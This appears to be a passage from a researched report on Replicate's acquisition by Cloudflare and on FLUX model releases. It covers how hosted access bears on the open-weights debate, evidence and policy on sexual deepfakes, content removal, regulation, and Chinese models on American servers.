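The next FLUX release suggests that competition played a part in the sale, although neither company gave it as a reason. Black Forest Labs launched FLUX.2 on 25 November, between the sale's announcement and its completion. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) lists seven hosts for the downloadable [dev] version, including Replicate and Cloudflare as separate entries. Companies that offer the same weights have to compete on price, speed or convenience. Replicate, which had rented most of its hardware, would have found it difficult to compete with larger companies in these ways.

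FLUX.2 [dev] gave people more reason to use a host because it needs so much memory. At two bytes per parameter, its 32 billion parameters take up 64 GB, and the 24-billion-parameter model that interprets the prompt takes up another 48 GB. Black Forest Labs worked with Nvidia on an 8-bit version for gaming GPUs.

Cloudflare had already hosted FLUX.1 [schnell], whose Apache licence allowed this without separate permission. Cloudflare's *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025) describes Cloudflare's copy of FLUX.2 [dev] as the "licensed version". That copy accepted up to four reference images, each 512 pixels square, whereas Black Forest Labs advertised support for ten. As with Llama's context window, someone who tested the model through only one host could have underestimated its capabilities.

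### FLUX after the sale

Replicate continued to carry new FLUX models into 2026. Releasebot's *Replicate Release Notes* record that in December 2025 FLUX.2 became the default in Replicate's playground, where visitors compare models. IncidentHub's *Is Replicate Down?* lists a fault with the small FLUX.2 [klein] model in May 2026, so Replicate was running that model too.

The FLUX 3 announcements of 2026 do not name Replicate. The table draws on the launch posts, including the copies in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026).

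| Release | Weights public? | Commercial use on one's own machines | Hosted access named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev], August 2024 | Yes | Needs a separate licence | Replicate, fal.ai |
| FLUX1.1 [pro], October 2024 | No | Not offered at launch | The maker's API and partners, including Replicate |
| FLUX.2 [dev], November 2025 | Yes | Needs a separate licence | Seven hosts, including Replicate and Cloudflare |
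| FLUX 3 Video, August 2026 | No | Not offered at launch | The maker's API and unnamed "select partners" |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein, October 2026 | Yes | Free below $5 million in annual revenue | The maker's API, Hugging Face |
| FLUX 3.1 Image, 3 December 2026 | No | By agreement with the maker | The maker's studio and API |

Replicate may be one of the unnamed partners for FLUX 3 Video and could add the other models later. The newest, FLUX 3.1 Image, was only two days old on 5 December. Still, Black Forest Labs named Replicate in its first announcement, when it needed help reaching programmers, but by late 2026 it was sending programmers to its own API first.

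The October release also weakens both reasons a small business had for using Replicate in 2024. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion parameters, and an 8-bit version runs on gaming GPUs with as little as 8 GB of memory. On an RTX 4070, a fairly ordinary card, it makes an image in under nine seconds. A company with less than $5 million in revenue can run it commercially without paying for permission. Such a company may still want a host if it has many users, but it no longer needs one just to sell the images.

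### Replicate inside Cloudflare

By April 2026 Replicate's staff had joined Cloudflare's AI Platform team, and Cloudflare (2026) wrote that the two groups no longer considered themselves separate teams. They were moving Replicate's hosted models onto Cloudflare's infrastructure and connecting its catalogue to AI Gateway, a Cloudflare service that sends requests to models from many companies and puts them on one bill. AI Gateway then offered a little over 70 models, so most of Replicate's 50,000 models were not yet available there. Cloudflare was also using Cog to package customers' own models, but only for some customers.

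Hardware remained a constraint. In May and early June 2026, IncidentHub recorded two shortages of H100 GPUs on Replicate and a period of long setup times on other GPU types.

In November 2026 Replicate was still operating under its own name, with a separate entry on Cloudflare's status page. On 13 November Cloudflare (2026) restricted model publishing on Replicate because of a fault in the registry that stores the models' containers. Four days later, Cloudflare warned in *Errors and stalled predictions on some models* (2026) that some requests were failing or never finishing. These notices show that people were still publishing and running models on Replicate, but not whether the move to Cloudflare's infrastructure was complete. At the end of that month, Replicate's pricing page still listed GPU prices by the second, and its FLUX examples were [dev] and [schnell] from August 2024 and FLUX1.1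 [pro] from October 2024.

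## What easy hosted access changes in the dispute over open weights

People can download a model's published weights without having the hardware to run it. Anyone can get the files for FLUX.2 [dev], for example, but an ordinary laptop can't usefully run the model. A host like Replicate lets people use such models without owning the hardware. The dispute over open weights has mostly been about whether companies should publish them, and hosting complicates the arguments on both sides.

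### Release and access

Solaiman (2023) ranked ways of releasing a model on six levels, from fully closed to fully open, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Hosted access, API access and downloadable weights are separate levels, although Stable Diffusion is available in all three ways. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that people may be unable to use what a company has released. They divided access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and the skill it demands) and utility (whether the model can do what the person needs, for example in their language).

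Hosted access helps people without a GPU most with resourcing. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least $200,000 worth of GPUs, even with the weights rounded to 8 bits. At the API prices they list, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token reply cost 1.3 cents, so $200,000 would have paid for about 15 million requests. A host also removes most of the technical work. It does much less for the model's utility, and can reduce that utility by rounding the weights or shortening the context window.

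### The people a host can cut off

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) credits open weights with spreading innovation, research and scrutiny beyond the companies that make the models. Its 25 authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper also presents the case against open weights. It cites critics such as Elizabeth Seger, who worry that malicious users can get the weights too and that the developer cannot take them back.

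Hosting strengthens the arguments both for and against open weights, because more people can benefit from a model or misuse it when they don't need a GPU. Solaiman, of Hugging Face, and colleagues acknowledge that easy interfaces help malicious users who have few computer skills.

But a host can also limit or block its users. Kapoor and colleagues add that hosts know which models they run, so developers could work with them on monitoring.

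Replicate makes misuse easier mainly for people who can't run open-weight models themselves, and it can quickly end their access by closing their accounts. Skilled users with good GPUs have little need for Replicate, so closing their accounts does little to stop them. A host can therefore, in principle, stop much of the misuse it makes possible, unless users move to a less careful host, but how much it stops in practice depends on what it checks.

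### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models, web searches or older software. In their framework, an analyst names a threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, and then looks for evidence that open models increase that risk. The analyst also assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

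They then applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned open model lets non-experts do it, and many image models run on a phone or laptop. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. Models have improved so much since February 2024, when they made these judgements, that the second needs redoing before anyone relies on it.

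The method also works for hosts, if we assume the weights are already public. Replicate adds little for a person who has a gaming computer and wants to run Stable Diffusion. But individuals get nearly all their practical access to Llama 3.1 405B through hosts. A host therefore adds more risk with a large model than with a small one, but it also has more control, because a banned customer cannot simply run the large model at home.

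The Washington think tank CNAS (June 2026) argued for judging Chinese AI systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. CNAS was not replying directly to Kapoor and colleagues, who compare open models with existing tools in general, but its argument points to a weakness in marginal comparisons. Ten releases might together add a great deal even if each adds little to the one before.

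### Evidence from sexual deepfakes

The best evidence of misuse concerns downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied fine-tuned image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing such models. The researchers used the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and for ethical reasons did not generate any images.

Researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths also had a LoRA tag. Some of the people depicted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

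The researchers then labelled 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on the two sites by hand. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the FLUX variants targeted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out. The timing suggests that FLUX made deepfakes easier, though other causes are possible.

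These numbers support the "considerable" verdict, but they don't show how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues' study implicates the sites that distribute weights, but it didn't measure use through hosts, so it provides no evidence about Replicate. Some creators needed only about 20 pictures of a person, roughly the number in a typical FLUX training run on Replicate. Replicate's rules matter because its customers don't need their own GPU to train a model.

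Hosted services are part of the wider problem. "Nudify" websites make fake nude pictures from photographs, and their users don't have to download a model. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 such sites. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also found that the sites depended on a few infrastructure providers. However, hosting or delivering a website is different from running the model behind it, and neither finding connects these sites to Replicate.

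### What Replicate forbids and what it checks

Stable Diffusion's licence requires a host to bind its users to the licence's restrictions. Replicate's *Terms of service* (2026), last updated on 1 April, do this by requiring customers to obey the licence of every model they use, so breaking a model's licence also breaks Replicate's terms. Replicate also has its own list of banned uses, including nonconsensual nudity, child exploitation, harassment, impersonation without consent, malware, weapons development and political advertising.

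Customers own what they upload and what they generate, including fine-tunes, subject to the original model's licence. If they publish a model on Replicate, other users receive a perpetual right to run it there, but Replicate can remove the model or make it private at any time and for any reason.

Replicate's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the company to review customers' activity automatically or by hand, suspend accounts and report people to the police. But its routine checks are weaker on the API, where app developers probably generate most of their images. According to the January 2025 version of Replicate's *Safety checking*, the company filtered images for people using FLUX, Stable Diffusion XL and their fine-tunes on its website. API customers had more discretion over filtering, partly because the filters sometimes blocked harmless pictures.

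Replicate's *Data retention* stated in July 2026 that the company deletes the inputs, outputs and logs of API requests after an hour by default, but keeps runs from the website indefinitely. (A version from April 2025 gave a 90-day limit for most website runs.) Deletion protects customers' privacy, but if someone finds a fake picture of herself a week later, Replicate may be unable to match it to a request. The company can probably still tell which account ran which model, because it uses server logs and API call records to settle billing disputes.

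The users of an app built on Replicate may have no Replicate account. Replicate can cut off the whole app, but it has to rely on the developer to deal with one abusive user.

There seems to be no public case of Replicate punishing a customer for misuse, or of investigators tracing sexual deepfakes to its service. That may reflect a lack of abuse, but journalists have paid much more attention to Civitai and Hugging Face.

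The closest documented case involves OctoML, a company that ran Civitai's image generator on its cloud service. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that people were using the generator to make sexual images of real people and images that could count as child abuse material. According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, internal communications showed that OctoML already knew some users were making sexually explicit material. OctoML could have acted earlier, but it took the news report to make it announce new safeguards and then, within days, drop Civitai. Civitai kept operating, and a year later users uploaded nearly 2,400 AI models of celebrities to it in a single month.

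### What removal achieves

Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* that deciding what to remove is difficult because a model is partly content and partly a tool. It can reproduce material from its training data, and different people may use it for good or bad ends. They count Replicate among model marketplaces, although their case studies are of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai.

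In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, had it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, initially suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the web demo and one-click deployment, which would have made the model harder to use but left the weights available. Hugging Face eventually blocked access altogether, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

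Blocking a model on one site doesn't remove the copies people already have. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had time to save the models first, and they put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when a journalist sent Hugging Face links to models that broke its rules, it took down only some of them. Still, 5,000 is only about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made many of the models harder to find.

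Hosts also drop models for ordinary commercial reasons. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* lists 18 entries for retirement on 30 May 2026, including eight versions of Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, to make room for newer models. Developers had to change their apps unless they used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model; Cloudflare would redirect those requests to its more expensive successor.

The list covered Workers AI, not Replicate. Anyone with the weights could keep running the retired Llama models, and any other host could offer them under Meta's licence. But when a company withdraws a proprietary model, researchers can't repeat their experiments on it. Kapoor and colleagues consider this harmful to science.

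### Laws on images and laws on models

Gorwa and Veale thought model marketplaces were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum", with neither platform law nor AI law clearly covering them. Legislators have since done more about harmful images than about the models that produce them.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a way to remove them on request, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The act could plausibly cover a picture shared publicly on Replicate, but it less clearly covers a fine-tune that can make such pictures. Copyright law is more settled, and Replicate accepts takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and may ban repeat infringers.

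Hawkins and colleagues describe two relevant European Union laws. The Digital Services Act requires platforms that moderate users' content to have a notice-and-takedown procedure, and this requirement probably applies to Replicate when users upload models. The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic media to make the output identifiable, for example with a watermark. When an app uses FLUX through Replicate, the provider could be Black Forest Labs, Replicate or the app's developer, perhaps depending on how each offers the system.

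The British government has proposed a more direct approach, making it a crime to supply nudification tools.

### Chinese models on American servers

Replicate also hosts Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1 and Wan 2.1. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of such models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, they compare the models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, but which later cost billions of dollars to remove.

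The chairmen distinguish hosting in the United States from other use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers there. The committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

The chairmen's other objections remain, because moving a model to an American server does not change its weights. They warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. They also worry about dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months. But DoorDash could keep running its downloaded copy in the meantime, so this dependence is weaker than dependence on a supplier who can stop deliveries.

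Buying access to a model from a US company doesn't guarantee American hosting. Replicate's terms cover "marketplace models", which outside companies run and Replicate only makes available. Replicate disclaims control over how these models use customers' content. It is unclear whether the proprietary Chinese video models it offers, such as ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling, are marketplace models. If they are, a customer's prompts may leave Replicate's control, and the reassurance that applied to Airbnb would not apply. The committees considered such services from the start, since the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) includes Chinese models available through an API.

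### Runs and downloads

All of this matters more if Replicate was a main channel for open models, but the available counts don't show whether it was. Hawkins and colleagues report that around the start of 2025, people were downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and FLUX.1 [dev] about 1.1 million times. Replicate's main Stable Diffusion page had 110 million runs by March 2025, or roughly 3.5 million a month since the model's release.

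The monthly figures for Stable Diffusion measure different things, even though they look similar. A run on Replicate is one request, while a download from Hugging Face is a copy of the model, which its owner might never open or might use to make 10,000 pictures. In principle, Replicate could have served all 110 million runs from a single download. If each Hugging Face download led to 100 pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 would account for 300 million a month, more than 80 times the monthly average on Replicate's page.

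Neither figure measures how many people use a model. One person may download a model several times, and an automated system may download it again every time it starts. On Replicate, a single app can run a model millions of times for an unknown number of users.

Catalogue sizes are somewhat easier to compare. Hugging Face had more than 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues were writing, and Replicate had about 50,000 in November 2025, although both totals include many small fine-tunes. Hugging Face was clearly the larger channel for distributing weights.

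Replicate's share of hosted use is harder to estimate. A fair comparison would need request counts for the same model in the same month from Replicate, fal.ai, Together AI and the large cloud companies.
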